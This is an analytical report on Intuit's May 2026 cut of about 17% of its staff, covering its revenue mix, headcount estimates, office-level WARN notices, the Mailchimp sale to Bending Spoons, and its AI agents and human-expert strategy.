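# Intuit's May 2026 layoff of 17% of its staff and its AI strategy

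## Intuit's business before the layoff and the meanings of "AI layoff"

On 20 May 2026 Intuit, the American software company behind TurboTax and QuickBooks, announced that it would cut 17% of its full-time staff, about 3,000 people. In that day's results release, Intuit (2026) said it was making the cuts "to simplify its organizational structure and become a faster, leaner, more focused company". The technology site TechCrunch had already reported the layoff that morning under the headline *Intuit to lay off over 3,000 employees to refocus on AI* (Iyer, 2026). When an analyst asked about the reason on the earnings call that afternoon, chief executive Sasan Goodarzi and chief financial officer Sandeep Aujla answered that the decision was "not about AI" (CFO Dive, 2026).

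The headlines had a source inside the company, a memo that Goodarzi emailed to staff that day and Reuters saw. Singh and Singh report in *Exclusive-Intuit to cut 17% of global jobs to streamline operations, memo shows* that Goodarzi wrote that the layoffs would sharpen the company's focus on its "Big Bets", Intuit's name for its three stated priorities, one of which is its AI platform. Hours later, he said that the layoffs were not about AI. Whether he contradicted himself depends on what "about AI" means and on what sort of business Intuit is.

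### What Intuit sells

Intuit, founded in 1983 and based in Mountain View, California, has about 100 million customers. About 92% of its revenue comes from the United States. Most of that revenue comes from four products, which Intuit (2025) described in an update to its annual report.

QuickBooks, the largest, is accounting software that small businesses use to track income and expenses, send invoices, pay bills and produce financial reports. Businesses pay a subscription, and often pay extra for services that connect to their accounts, such as payroll, card processing and loans. In fiscal 2025 the online services, including Mailchimp, brought in $4.2 billion, slightly more than the $4.1 billion from online accounting subscriptions. The older desktop versions and related services brought in another $2.8 billion. For larger firms with several legal entities, Intuit sells a related but bigger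 product called Intuit Enterprise Suite.

Taxpayers in the United States and Canada use TurboTax, the Intuit product most Americans know, to prepare and file their income tax returns. Customers pay for the software, for optional expert help, and for add-ons such as getting a refund early, but Intuit expected about 7 million people to use TurboTax for free in the 2026 season, down from 8 million the year before.

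Credit Karma earns its money from financial companies rather than from the members who use it. Members see their credit scores and get recommendations for credit cards, loans and insurance. A bank or card issuer pays Intuit when a member takes out a card or loan. For mortgages and insurance, companies mostly pay for clicks on advertisements or for sales leads. As a result, Credit Karma's revenue growth varies widely, from 3% in fiscal 2024 to 34% in fiscal 2025.

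Mailchimp sends marketing emails and text messages for small businesses. It is the smallest of the four and had more or less stopped growing before the layoff. Its revenue rose by only $20 million in fiscal 2025, which Intuit attributed to higher prices. Intuit still owned Mailchimp when it announced the cuts. In August 2026 it moved the product into its own segment and forecast no growth for it, as The Next Web's *Intuit is separating Mailchimp out and guiding it to zero growth* (2026) reported. In November it agreed to sell Mailchimp to the Italian software company Bending Spoons for roughly $3.68 billion in cash and stock, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q1 2027* (2026).

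The table shows revenue in billions of dollars for the last full year before the layoff and for the year of the layoff. ProTax, the small remaining line, is tax software for professional accountants.

| Product | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| QuickBooks and other business products | 11.1, with Mailchimp | about 11.6 |
| Mailchimp | in the figure above | about 1.3 |
| TurboTax | 4.9 | 5.3 |
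| Credit Karma | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| ProTax | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 18.8 | 21.4 |

Two of these numbers are estimates. When Intuit (2026) reported its full-year results in August, it published no separate figure for Mailchimp. But it forecast $1.256 billion to $1.266 billion for the following year and called that a change of between minus 1% and zero, which puts fiscal 2026 at about $1.27 billion. Subtracting this from the revenue of the whole business segment, $12.9 billion, leaves about $11.6 billion for QuickBooks and its relatives. (Older documents also show $2.3 billion for Credit Karma in fiscal 2025. Intuit restated the figure after it merged its consumer businesses.)

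### Doing it yourself and getting help

TurboTax consists of two businesses. In DIY tax, customers prepare their own returns by answering questions in the software, which does the calculations. In assisted tax, which Intuit sells as TurboTax Live, a human expert advises the customer or prepares the whole return.

The assisted side has grown very quickly. Intuit (2025) reported that TurboTax Live revenue rose 47% in fiscal 2025, to $2.0 billion. It rose another 37% in fiscal 2026 and made up 53% of all TurboTax revenue. Most of TurboTax's revenue therefore comes from returns that involve a human expert, whose wages are among Intuit's costs. This is unusual for a software company, and it complicates the question of how AI will affect jobs at Intuit. AI could do the experts' work. It could also let each expert handle more returns, which might mean fewer experts or, if enough customers come,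 more of them. Intuit calls its strategy an "AI-driven expert platform", which covers software, AI and human experts sold together.

The two sides also depend on each other. More than three-quarters of the customers that TurboTax Live added in fiscal 2026 had traded up from DIY, Goodarzi said in Intuit's *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026). A shrinking DIY business would therefore leave fewer people to trade up later, and the DIY business was losing customers. In the same remarks, Goodarzi said that price had become the main reason people leave TurboTax, and that the company had lost good DIY customers to "lower-cost providers". Those providers were not necessarily AI rivals.

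### Fiscal years and two kinds of profit

Intuit's fiscal 2026 ran from 1 August 2025 to 31 July 2026. Its business is more seasonal than most companies' because of taxes. TurboTax took in $4.4 billion of its $5.3 billion for the year between February and April, and $153 million in the following quarter. Intuit announced the layoff in that last quarter, just after its busiest period.

The company also publishes two versions of its profit. GAAP profit follows standard American accounting rules ("generally accepted accounting principles"). Non-GAAP profit excludes items that the company does not regard as part of its ongoing business. In fiscal 2025 Intuit's operating income, meaning profit before interest and tax, was $4.9 billion under GAAP and $7.6 billion on a non-GAAP basis. Almost $2.0 billion of the gap was pay that employees received in shares. Most of the rest was amortization, the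 gradual writing-off of technology, customer relationships and brand names from companies Intuit had bought.

Non-GAAP profit also excludes restructuring charges, the one-time costs of a reorganization, which here are mostly severance pay and benefits. The cost of dismissing 3,000 people therefore doesn't reduce non-GAAP profit, but the savings from a smaller payroll increase it.

On the day it announced the layoff, Intuit raised its full-year forecasts for revenue and every non-GAAP measure. But its forecast for GAAP operating income was about $5.7 billion, slightly below the $5.78 billion to $5.86 billion it had forecast in August 2025, because it now included $300 million in restructuring charges. Aujla told Fortune (2026) that the GAAP numbers would also have beaten expectations "if it wasn't for the restructuring charge we took". That is arithmetically correct, since the forecast would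 be about $6.0 billion without the charges.

Since August 2026, Intuit has counted pay in shares as a cost in its non-GAAP figures as well as its GAAP ones. Its non-GAAP operating income for fiscal 2026 was $8.9 billion under the old definition and would be about $6.9 billion under the new one.

### The company on the eve of the cuts

Intuit had about 18,200 employees in seven countries on 31 July 2025, according to its report to stakeholders (Intuit, 2025). This is the usual baseline for the layoff, and the 3,000 jobs cut are about 17% of it, although the figure was almost ten months old by May 2026. The company had already cut about 1,800 people in 2024.

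Intuit was profitable and growing before the layoff, so financial trouble doesn't explain it. In fiscal 2025, revenue grew 16% and net income grew 31% to $3.9 billion. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, revenue was $17.1 billion, up from $15.0 billion a year earlier, and net income was $4.2 billion, up from $3.5 billion.

Much of the growth, however, came from earning more per customer, and less came from adding customers. In fiscal 2025 the number of paying customers for Intuit's online business products rose 5%, while the average revenue from each rose 14%. TurboTax revenue rose that year even though the number of returns fell. A company can grow this way for quite a while, but it becomes vulnerable if a competitor offers the same thing for less.

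Investors had meanwhile turned against the stock. The shares closed at $383.93 on 20 May, down 42% since the start of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intuit to Cut 17% of Workers to ‘Simplify’ Structure* (2026). That includes a 4% drop that day after news of the cuts got out, so the earlier loss was about 40%. Profits were rising throughout, which suggests that investors were worried about the future rather than the latest results. It is plausible, but not established, that they feared AI would displace tax and accounting software. Intuit itself had told investors in November 2025 that "disruptive start-ups, emerging ecosystems, and mega-platforms" were using new technology to make its markets more competitive. By May 2026 it had also signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots could either showcase Intuit's products or replace them.

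### Three ways AI can be behind a job cut

People use "AI layoff" to mean different things. The broadest useful term is *AI-linked layoff*, a job cut that the company, the press or investors connect with AI in any way. Intuit's layoff is AI-linked in this sense because so many people made that connection. There are three main possibilities for what the real link was, if there was one.

*Replacement* means that the work continues but AI does it, or lets fewer people do it. For example, a payroll company dismisses 40 of its 50 data-entry clerks because an AI system now reads the timesheets.

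*Reallocation* means the company cuts jobs to free up money for building or buying AI. For example, a supermarket chain closes its customer magazine, rather than having AI write it, and uses the salaries to hire machine-learning engineers.

*Competitive pressure* means the company cuts jobs because AI products threaten its sales, or because investors fear they will. For example, a translation agency might lose half its clients to a free chatbot and lay off translators because it has too little work for them.

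All three can be true of one layoff, as they would be if the translation agency gave its remaining routine jobs to a machine and put the wages it saved into its own AI product. Each can also occur alone, and a company can cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having hired too many managers.

These meanings should be kept apart because they need different evidence. Establishing replacement requires knowing what the dismissed people did, whether that work is still needed, and who or what does it now. Heavy use of AI at the company isn't enough, since the AI may be doing something else. Reallocation is a claim about money, so the evidence to check is the accounts, which may show whether the savings went into AI, into profit or back to shareholders. A rise in AI spending after a layoff is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company as profitable as Intuit could pay for more AI without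 dismissing anyone. Establishing competitive pressure requires signs that customers are leaving for AI products, or that investors expect them to, and some reason to think that managers made the cuts in response.

The technology site SiliconANGLE's headline, *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026), continued "but refuses to blame AI". Given this distinction, both halves could be true, because "to focus on AI" is a claim of reallocation, while Intuit most specifically denied replacement. SiliconANGLE reported the company's insistence that it was not replacing anyone through automation, and Aujla said that the cuts were not directly tied to Intuit's own use of AI, according to Christopher (2026), in *Intuit*, a Los Angeles Times story. "Not about AI", taken literally, is a much broader denial, since it would also rule out reallocation and competitive pressure.

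Whether a company attributes a layoff to AI or denies that AI played a part, its statement is weak evidence of the cause. Singh and Singh noted that Block, Amazon and Pinterest were among the companies that announced cuts in 2026, when some employers attributed layoffs to efficiency gains from AI. They also noted that two executives had told Reuters in January that companies would use AI as an excuse for layoffs they were already planning. An employer may blame AI to look modern instead of badly run, or deny AI's role to reassure its remaining staff or customers who pay for a human expert.

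## The jobs, units and offices that were cut

The jobs a company cuts are usually better evidence of its reasons than what its executives tell analysts. Intuit described the jobs it cut but gave almost no numbers for them. The fullest description is in Goodarzi's memo, which Intuit (2026) published on its blog the same day. He wrote that Intuit would remove layers of management, cut "coordination heavy roles", bring its teams together in fewer places, eliminate jobs that existed in both TurboTax and Credit Karma, and move resources away from weaker areas, of which he named only Mailchimp.

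Intuit gave no breakdown of the layoff by unit, job or country, and Goodarzi put no figures on any of the five changes. Intuit's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice that American companies file with the securities regulator after an important event, gives only the overall 17%. On the earnings call, Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked how much of the restructuring came from AI efficiencies and how much from shrinking Mailchimp. According to Insider Monkey's *Intuit Inc. (NASDAQ:INTU) Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Goodarzi listed reasons but gave no numbers, and Aujla gave none either.

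The only evidence of which change mattered most is the order in which Goodarzi listed them, and that is weak evidence. He started with management layers and came to Mailchimp "last but not least".

### Managers, coordinators and some engineers

In the memo, Goodarzi wrote that too many management layers had "slowed the flow of information" in parts of the company. On the call, he said he wanted to push decisions down to "frontline folks that are the builders". Aujla told Fortune that Intuit should "operate more like builders who are entrepreneurs". With fewer layers, a proposal needs fewer approvals, and each remaining manager usually supervises more people. Goodarzi said Intuit had "significantly" reduced the number of layers, but he didn't say how many there had been or how many were left.

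By his account, this led to the cuts in coordination-heavy roles. Suppose a new payroll feature needs approval from three vice-presidents, each with their own team and budget. Somebody has to keep the shared schedule, chase the team that is late, and prepare slides for the meeting where the vice-presidents decide. If one vice-president can decide alone, much of that work disappears, and no person or machine has to take it over.

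Two of the jobs Goodarzi named, "PMO" and "biz ops", fit this description well. Staff in the PMO, or project management office, track work that several teams share. Biz ops, or business operations, staff typically handle planning, budgets and performance reviews for a unit's leaders. Large organizations need such people largely because of their size, so a simpler Intuit would plausibly need fewer of them.

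He also named product managers, who decide what a team should build and in what order, and designers, who work out how the product looks and behaves. They are a less obvious fit because they make the product as well as coordinate. Goodarzi also gave a different reason for including them. The transcript is garbled at this point, but he seems to have meant that Intuit had more product managers and designers than it needed "because of what is possible in terms of how fast you can build". That reason concerns the speed of the work and has little to do with layers of management. Of the jobs he listed, these are the ones AI could most easily have made less necessary, though he didn't say it had.

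Constellation Research's *Intuit plots AI agent expansion in August with consumption model* (2026), which summarized the call, described the coordination-heavy roles as "including product managers and designers" and left out project management and business operations. Its readers would think Intuit had mainly cut its product teams, while readers of the memo, which names no job titles in this category, would think of administrators.

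Intuit probably cut engineers as well, even though the talk of freeing the builders suggests that only the people around them lost their jobs. In the memo, Goodarzi wrote that the company was "streamlining parts of our engineering and product organizations" as part of moving resources to faster-growing businesses. Neither he nor Aujla mentioned engineers when they explained the cuts on the call, and there is no way to tell how many Intuit cut.

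Goodarzi said on the call that Intuit had been studying what slowed it down "for the last year", but in the memo he wrote of "the past several months". If the longer period is right, the work began well before the 2026 tax season, in which TurboTax lost price-sensitive customers. Goodarzi told Alex Zukin, an analyst at Wolfe Research, that he "would not connect the workforce reductions at all to the DIY tax" results. An early start would support him a little, but Intuit could still have decided the size of the cut in the final weeks, when it knew how the season had gone.

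### Merging TurboTax and Credit Karma

Intuit bought Credit Karma in 2020 and spent the following years joining it to TurboTax. Most people open TurboTax for a few weeks a year, while Credit Karma gives them a reason to come back in any month. A tax return also contains information useful for recommending a loan or credit card, such as the customer's income, and often produces a refund the customer wants quickly.

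The figures that Goodarzi gave on the call suggest that the combination was working. Customers who used both products brought in about 30% more revenue each than customers who used only one. The number of people who began their tax return inside Credit Karma rose 54% in the 2026 season. For members with simple finances, the software could complete up to 80% of the return before they even reached TurboTax. (The first of these numbers is weaker than it looks, since people with more complicated finances may be likelier to use both products in the first place.)

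A merger of this kind almost inevitably makes some jobs redundant. Two separately run consumer products each need staff for marketing, customer accounts, data and product planning. The company needs both sets of staff while engineers connect the products, and perhaps extra people to manage the project, but it needs fewer people afterwards. Goodarzi wrote that the integration was "largely complete", and he said on the call that the combined business had "a lot of duplication".

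Cutting duplicate staff is the most ordinary of the five changes. Companies did this after mergers long before they had AI, and the end of the integration explains why Intuit would do it in 2026 rather than two years earlier. But the overlap may not account for a large part of the 17%. Goodarzi named no job titles here, and his explanation would be equally plausible for a hundred people or a thousand.

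### How many people left

The usual figure of about 3,000 job cuts is based on 17% of the 18,200 employees in the July 2025 count, which is 3,094. Because the company said "approximately 17%", the true share could be from 16.5% to 17.5%, or 3,003 to 3,185 people. The estimate may also be slightly off because the 17% applies to full-time staff, while the 18,200 may include some part-time employees.

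The bigger problem is that the count is old, but two newer figures are available. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Intuit have?* (2026), an estimate from a workforce-data company, put the total at 18,901 in June 2026, after the announcement but before most of the departures. The second figure, 18,600, appears on Morningstar's *Intuit Inc* page and on Google Finance's page of the same name, which showed about 18,000 on 25 August 2026 and 18,600 by 6 October. Intuit normally files its annual report around the start of September, so 18,600 is probably the headcount from the fiscal 2026 report, counted on 31 July 2026.

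If so, Intuit's headcount rose by 400 in the year it cut 17% of its staff. In the memo, Goodarzi gave departing employees in the United States a last day of 31 July 2026, the same day Intuit counts its employees for the annual report. The 18,600 therefore probably includes most of the people who were about to leave, because people are still employees on their last day.

If 18,600 people instead remained after the cuts, Intuit would have had about 22,400 employees beforehand (18,600 divided by 0.83), over 4,000 more than the previous July, and a 17% cut would have eliminated about 3,800 jobs. Nobody reported figures like these. Intuit could also have reached 18,600 by hiring some 3,000 people between May and July, but that is hard to believe during a layoff.

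Seventeen percent of the workforce was about 3,160 people on the more likely reading, or about 3,210 based on Revelio Labs' estimate. "About 3,000" is therefore a fair round number, but probably slightly too low. A cut of 3,160 would leave Intuit with roughly 15,400 employees, not counting later hires.

Stock Analysis' *Intuit Inc. (BIT:1INTU)* (2026) lists 13,500 employees in July 2021 and 17,300 a year later, after Intuit bought Mailchimp. At 15,400 employees, Intuit would be back between those two levels, with far more revenue than it had then.

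Intuit's headcount may not stay at that level, however. The company cut about 1,800 people in 2024, but it had 18,200 employees in both July 2023 and July 2025. It had replaced the people it dismissed, though not necessarily with people who did the same jobs. Intuit was also hiring in 2026. Revelio Labs counted 2,059 active job postings, only 1.5% fewer than in 2025, and Goodarzi said on the call that Intuit was expanding its direct sales team by about 30% to win more mid-sized businesses. The 17% is therefore the share of staff who lost their jobs, and may be a poor guide to how much smaller the company became. The July 2027 headcount will be the first annual count to show the difference.

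### Where they worked

Legally required notices show where some of the jobs were cut. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large American employers to give workers and the authorities 60 days' notice of certain closures and mass layoffs. On 20 May, an Intuit human-resources executive notified Nevada officials that the company would permanently dismiss 162 employees from its Reno office, starting on 31 July (Strauss, 2026, *WARN Notice of Reduction in Force*). For California, Layoff Tracker, a website that compiles such notices, lists 910 job losses at four Intuit offices.

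The table combines the two and compares them with the estimate of 3,094 job losses.

| Office | Jobs cut | Share of the layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, California (headquarters) | 493 | 16% |
| San Diego, California | 277 | 9% |
| Reno, Nevada (closing) | 162 | 5% |
| Woodland Hills, California (closing) | 90 | 3% |
| San Francisco, California | 50 | 2% |
| All five offices | 1,072 | 35% |
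| Location not known | about 2,020 | 65% |

Goodarzi said Intuit would wind down its Reno and Woodland Hills offices as part of gathering its teams in "strategic hubs". He added that the company was "reducing our presence in other locations", which he didn't name. In the 8-K, Intuit said only that it was "considering the closure of certain of its sites" in order to grow its technology teams in strategic locations.

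The two office closures are the most visible part of the layoff, but they account for only 252 jobs, about 8% of the total. Mountain View alone lost almost twice as many. About three-quarters of the 1,072 jobs with a known location were in offices that Intuit did not say it was closing. Some of those losses could also have come from bringing teams together, for example if Intuit moved a team's work from San Diego to Mountain View and some of its members didn't go with it. But nobody at Intuit described those cuts that way, and the cuts to managers and coordinators would explain them just as well.

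The map has other weaknesses. The Reno total includes remote employees, who may live outside Nevada. The Nevada figure comes directly from Intuit's letter, while the California figures come from a third party. Layoff Tracker lists California as the only affected state, so it missed Reno and may have missed cuts in other states too.

Much of the missing 65% may never have required a notice. Unless an employer closes a site or a whole unit within it, federal law requires a notice only when a layoff cuts at least 500 jobs at one site, or at least 50 jobs that make up a third of the site's staff. California's law is stricter and covers a layoff of 50 people at a sizable site, whatever their share of the staff, which is presumably why San Francisco, with exactly 50, is on the list. In a state without such a law, an office of 1,000 people could lose 300 of them without any public record. Sicurella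 (2026) reported in *Mailchimp sold to Bending Spoons for $3.7B in major Atlanta tech deal* that Intuit's office in Atlanta, where Mailchimp is based, has room for at least 1,000 employees. Mailchimp was the only business Goodarzi singled out for cuts, so Atlanta almost certainly lost jobs, but no figure is public.

Intuit also cut jobs outside the United States, where Goodarzi promised departing employees a package that would depend on local rules. In the 8-K, Intuit said it expected to finish nearly all of the cuts by 31 October 2026, "subject to local law and consultation requirements". It may have included that condition because some countries required it to consult employees before dismissing them. Intuit gave no totals for any country.

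Federal rules let an employer leave the affected job titles, and the number of people in each, out of a layoff notice if it keeps that information on site. In the Reno letter, Strauss cited the rule that allows this shorter notice. Intuit should therefore have an unpublished list of the jobs it cut in Reno, which would be far better evidence of who lost their jobs than anything Goodarzi or Aujla told analysts.

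### Mailchimp, from purchase to sale

Mailchimp is the only business whose cuts can be traced from cause to result. Three founders started it in Atlanta in 2001 and built it without outside investors, as Sicurella recounts. Intuit bought it in November 2021 for about $12 billion, according to Bramwell's *Intuit Agrees to Sell Mailchimp to Bending Spoons in $3.68 Billion Deal* (2026). Intuit was expanding beyond tax and accounting. Businesses that keep their books in QuickBooks also have to find customers, and the purchase let Intuit sell them tools for both.

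By the spring of 2026 Mailchimp was slowing the growth of Intuit's business division. Its revenue between February and April was slightly lower than a year earlier. The online services that Intuit sells to businesses grew 15% that quarter, or 22% excluding Mailchimp. Aujla said on the call that the company was still working on "improving churn and acquisition among smaller customers", meaning that too many small businesses were leaving and too few were joining. Chatbots that can write marketing campaigns compete with Mailchimp and may have contributed, but Aujla didn't blame AI.

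He said Intuit was cutting the jobs to bring Mailchimp's costs in line with its growth, which had stopped. He compared Mailchimp to the older desktop software, which Intuit runs for profit, using the cash to invest in its Big Bets and pay shareholders. A smaller Mailchimp team would go on improving the product for small businesses, developing text-message marketing and selling to mid-sized companies.

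Aujla argued that Intuit should not sell Mailchimp because its future cash flow was worth more to the company than a buyer was likely to pay "in the current equity and debt environment for software". Later in the call, he said that the prices on offer, measured as a multiple of revenue, "just are not there right now".

But on 19 November, almost exactly six months after the call, Intuit announced the sale of Mailchimp to Bending Spoons. It had given Mailchimp its own segment only three months earlier. Bending Spoons buys established internet businesses and already owns AOL, Vimeo and Eventbrite.

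The price of $3.68 billion is less than a third of what Intuit had paid for Mailchimp. Williams (2026), in *Bending Spoons acquires Mailchimp from Intuit for $3.68 billion*, explains that Bending Spoons will pay entirely in cash, and that Intuit will then put $368 million of the proceeds, a tenth of the price, into newly issued Bending Spoons shares. That leaves Intuit with about $3.3 billion in cash, before taxes and any adjustments. Some other reports described a deal in cash and stock. EconoTimes' *Intuit Agrees to Sell Mailchimp to Bending Spoons for $3.68 Billion* (2026) notes that Bending Spoons calls the $3.68 billion an enterprise value, which is the value of a business before counting its cash and debts, while Intuit calls it a base purchase price. The companies expect to complete the sale in early 2027 if regulators approve.

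In May, Aujla thought that keeping Mailchimp was worth more to Intuit than the price any buyer would pay under the conditions of the time. He didn't promise to keep the business, so the sale doesn't strictly contradict what he said. But by November Intuit had decided that selling was worth more, so either the price had gone up, the value of keeping Mailchimp had gone down, or his estimate of one of them had been wrong.

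It's hard to see why the price would have gone up. The sale price is about 2.9 times Mailchimp's estimated revenue of $1.27 billion for fiscal 2026, which is not a boom-time valuation. Investors don't seem to have grown keener on software companies either, judging by Intuit's own shares, which fell from $383.93 on the day of the layoff to $289.81 on 6 October. The buyer may explain the higher price. A company that specializes in mature internet brands may be able to run Mailchimp for less than Intuit can, and could therefore afford to pay more for it than the buyers Aujla had in mind.

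The value of keeping Mailchimp is also uncertain. To be worth $3.68 billion to an investor who wants a 12% annual return, it would roughly have to produce $440 million in cash every year, indefinitely, or about 35% of its revenue. A well-run software business can manage that margin, particularly after cutting staff, but one that is losing small customers may not be able to sustain it for decades. Aujla's position in May was reasonable if he expected Mailchimp's revenue to hold steady, but much less so if he expected it to shrink.

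A less charitable possibility is that he was bargaining. An owner who says it would rather keep a business can expect better offers than one who admits it wants to sell. The May job cuts could also have been preparation for a sale, because lower costs raise the profits a buyer sees, and so could the separate accounts from August. But both steps make equal sense for an owner who plans to keep a business for its cash, so they don't show whether Intuit wanted to sell. Nothing public shows that Intuit was negotiating with anyone in May.

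Aujla's judgment of the market was most likely sincere, but either went out of date quickly or was too pessimistic to begin with. His explanation of the job cuts is more convincing. In both May and November, Intuit treated Mailchimp as a business that had stopped growing and no longer deserved much investment, which is reason enough to cut its staff whether or not AI was involved.

Sicurella reported that it was unclear how the sale of Mailchimp would affect the Atlanta staff who kept their jobs in the May layoff. Luca Ferrari, the chief executive of Bending Spoons, said his company would "invest substantially" in Mailchimp, and an Intuit spokesperson called the Atlanta office a "key hub for attracting and retaining top talent". Any Mailchimp employees who transfer to Bending Spoons will drop out of Intuit's headcount in 2027 without being counted in any layoff figure.

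## Intuit's AI strategy and products

Intuit's strategy for the whole company is its AI-driven expert platform. Intuit holds a customer's financial records, AI uses them to do routine work such as sorting expenses or filling in a tax form, and a human expert checks the result or gives advice. The amount of expert help varies a lot. A freelancer on a cheap QuickBooks plan may never speak to an expert, while some TurboTax Live customers hand the whole job to one. Intuit is concentrating the strategy on its three Big Bets, which it listed in August 2026 as assisted tax, handling customers' money and mid-sized businesses.

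Intuit has customers' financial records that a general chatbot lacks. A chatbot can explain how to deduct the cost of a truck, but it has no record that a customer bought one in March unless someone provides it. In Intuit's *Third-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), Goodarzi said the platform had about 10 million business customers and 1 million accountants. In August he said that Intuit drew on more than 70,000 "tax and financial attributes" for each consumer.

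### One payment in QuickBooks

Suppose a small building firm spends $400 by card at a hardware store. The payment reaches QuickBooks through the bank feed, which copies transactions from the firm's bank account. Someone then has to decide what kind of expense it was and whether the firm has already recorded it. If the owner entered the store's bill last week, posting the card payment as a new expense would count the $400 twice.

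Intuit's accounting agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps. It does a first pass on a payment by suggesting a category and looking for an existing record that matches. Intuit's *A firm’s guide to our updates* (2026), written for accountants, describes two features added in August. Colored signals show which matches most need review, and warnings help prevent duplicate entries.

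Intuit says the AI ordinarily works in the background and the customer or their accountant approves the results. Customers on QuickBooks Online Advanced, the most expensive plan, can also turn on Books Upkeep. Bramwell (2026) explains in *Intuit Introduces New Capabilities Across Enterprise Suite, QBO Advanced* that the AI then handles high-confidence transactions by itself, under rules the customer sets, and passes only the exceptions to a person.

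The $400 could well be an exception if the builders were working on two houses that week. In one of Intuit's sample screens, an accounting firm asks its client which of two jobs a purchase was for and requests the receipt. If the $400 is recorded under the wrong house, one job looks more profitable than it was, and the owner may quote too low for the next one. The owner can now ask a chat assistant why profits fell last month, but the assistant and whoever prepares the tax return both work from the same records.

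The expert who checks the books may be the business's own accountant or an Intuit employee. Intuit sells bookkeeping services from its own staff inside QuickBooks, so it competes with the accountants who recommend QuickBooks to their clients. In August it stopped advertising these services to businesses that already have an accountant. If an accounting firm pays for a client's subscription, only that firm can now add the services.

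Intuit describes Books Upkeep differently to mid-sized businesses and accountants. According to Bramwell, it tells mid-sized businesses that AI does the work and people handle the exceptions. In its guide for accountants, an Intuit Expert "handles your client's ongoing categorization and matching" and regularly checks the books. Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither specifies how much of the work people do. The amount matters to the business because a service that takes an hour of a bookkeeper's time each month costs far more to run than one that takes five minutes.

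### One return in TurboTax Live

Under the plan Goodarzi described in August, a tax return would pass through similar stages. For example, a nurse who also rents out an apartment would upload her documents, and the software would read them and fill in much of the return. A "copilot", a chat assistant that can edit the return directly, would help with the rest, while other agents looked for credits and deductions and checked the return against the rules. If she then wanted help from an expert, the expert would receive the return with its full history and wouldn't have to start again.

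Intuit expected to offer this for "the vast majority of tax situations". This expectation was still a forecast in August, and the tax season that begins in January 2027 will be its first real test.

The expert reviews the return, signs it and takes responsibility for it, a role Goodarzi said AI "cannot replace". In the United States, a paid preparer must sign the return and can face penalties for certain errors, although the taxpayer remains responsible for its contents. If AI does most of the preparation, each expert can review and sign more returns in a day. Goodarzi said Intuit was building the system to "help experts serve more customers with greater efficiency".

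The number of TurboTax Live customers rose 38% in fiscal 2026, about as fast as the service's revenue, so the average customer paid about the same as the year before. Intuit expected the service's revenue growth to slow to the mid-teens in fiscal 2027 because fewer do-it-yourself customers would upgrade to it after two very good years.

### What customers are paying for

Goodarzi argues for keeping humans in the product because customers "buy confidence, not code". A mistake in a tax return or payroll can bring penalties, so people want assurance that someone competent has done the work. As evidence, he says customers pay accountants and tax experts at least seven times what they pay for software.

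On the call, he gave no source for the number, but it fits the market sizes he mentioned a few minutes later. Intuit values the American market for assisted tax preparation at $37 billion and for do-it-yourself preparation at $5 billion, a ratio of a little over seven to one.

The ratio supports his argument less than it appears to, because people who hire an accountant are buying labor as well as confidence, and an accountant's time costs more than a copy of TurboTax. The ratio would be high even if customers only wanted to avoid a tedious job. If customers are paying mainly for the labor, AI will make it cheaper and the $37 billion market will shrink for both Intuit and independent accountants, but most of the market should survive if they are paying mainly for someone to take responsibility.

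The growth of TurboTax Live supports Goodarzi's argument, since its customers chose a person's help over cheaper software. But software better than what they had in early 2026 may change that choice. The DIY results are evidence against his argument. Goodarzi said of DIY filers earning under $50,000 a year, "We lost on price." People with one employer and no investments apparently won't pay much extra for confidence.

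### The agents and how much customers use them

Intuit's first generative AI assistant for these products was Intuit Assist. In July 2025 the company added agents to QuickBooks that could carry out whole tasks. In October 2025 it introduced Intuit Intelligence, which links customer data, agents and human experts. It now appears to customers mostly as a chat window.

Intuit has published many figures about these products. Some measure how much customers use the AI, and Intuit presents others as evidence that customers benefit from it.

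| Reported figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent makes recommendations on over 50 million transactions a week | May 2026 | Activity |
| Over 75% of Intuit Enterprise Suite customers use agents every month | August 2026 | Activity |
| Over 150,000 accountants are on Intuit Accountant Suite | August 2026 | Activity |
| Business tax agent finds over $1,000 in extra deductions on average | February 2026 | Benefit |
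| Customers get paid four days faster | August 2026 | Benefit |
| Customers do 30% less manual work | August 2026 | Benefit |
| 78% of customers say the AI makes it easier to run their business | July 2025 | Opinion |

Fifty million transactions a week averages fewer than six for each of the 8.9 million paying online business customers Intuit had in July 2026, though some of them don't use the agent. The total also includes recommendations, whether or not they were correct or accepted.

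The business tax figure is closer to a real benefit, but a deduction reduces taxable income, not the tax itself. An owner who pays tax at 25% saves $250 from an extra $1,000 deduction. Intuit gave the average in February and said it put money "directly back into our customers' pockets". In May, Goodarzi said only that the agent was identifying "millions of dollars in deductions". At $1,000 each, 5,000 customers would account for $5 million.

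The claims about faster payment and less work depend on what Intuit compared, and Goodarzi didn't explain on the August call how the company had arrived at either number. The footnotes to an earlier Intuit announcement show the kind of evidence it has used. One cites a survey of Intuit Assist users that the company commissioned. Another cites a comparison, made between January and August 2024, of customers who used AI-drafted invoice reminders with customers who sent standard reminders to the same recipients. Using the same recipients stops a few slow payers from distorting the result, but the AI group consisted of people testing a new feature, who may have been keener than most to chase their invoices.

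Intuit Enterprise Suite, the product for larger firms, has the highest reported use of agents. FF News describes it as a single system for accounting across several companies, reporting, payments, payroll, human resources and marketing. By the summer of 2026, its sales were running at more than $145 million a year, four times the rate a year earlier. That is about 1% of the revenue of Intuit's business division, so the "over 75%" figure applies to a small and unusually demanding group of customers.

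AI has not obviously brought in more customers. In fiscal 2026, the first full year with agents in QuickBooks, the number of paying online business customers grew 3%, about two points less than the year before, while revenue per customer grew 15%. The number of American QuickBooks Online customers, excluding the self-employed, grew 6%. Agents may have helped Intuit sell more to existing customers. In February Aujla told Fortune (2026) that he expected agents to produce growth in three ways. Two were sales opportunities: spotting a gap in a customer's cash flow and offering a loan, and passing a hard problem to an expert who charges for the help. Intuit also earns money when an owner takes out a loan after a cash-flow warning.

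### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

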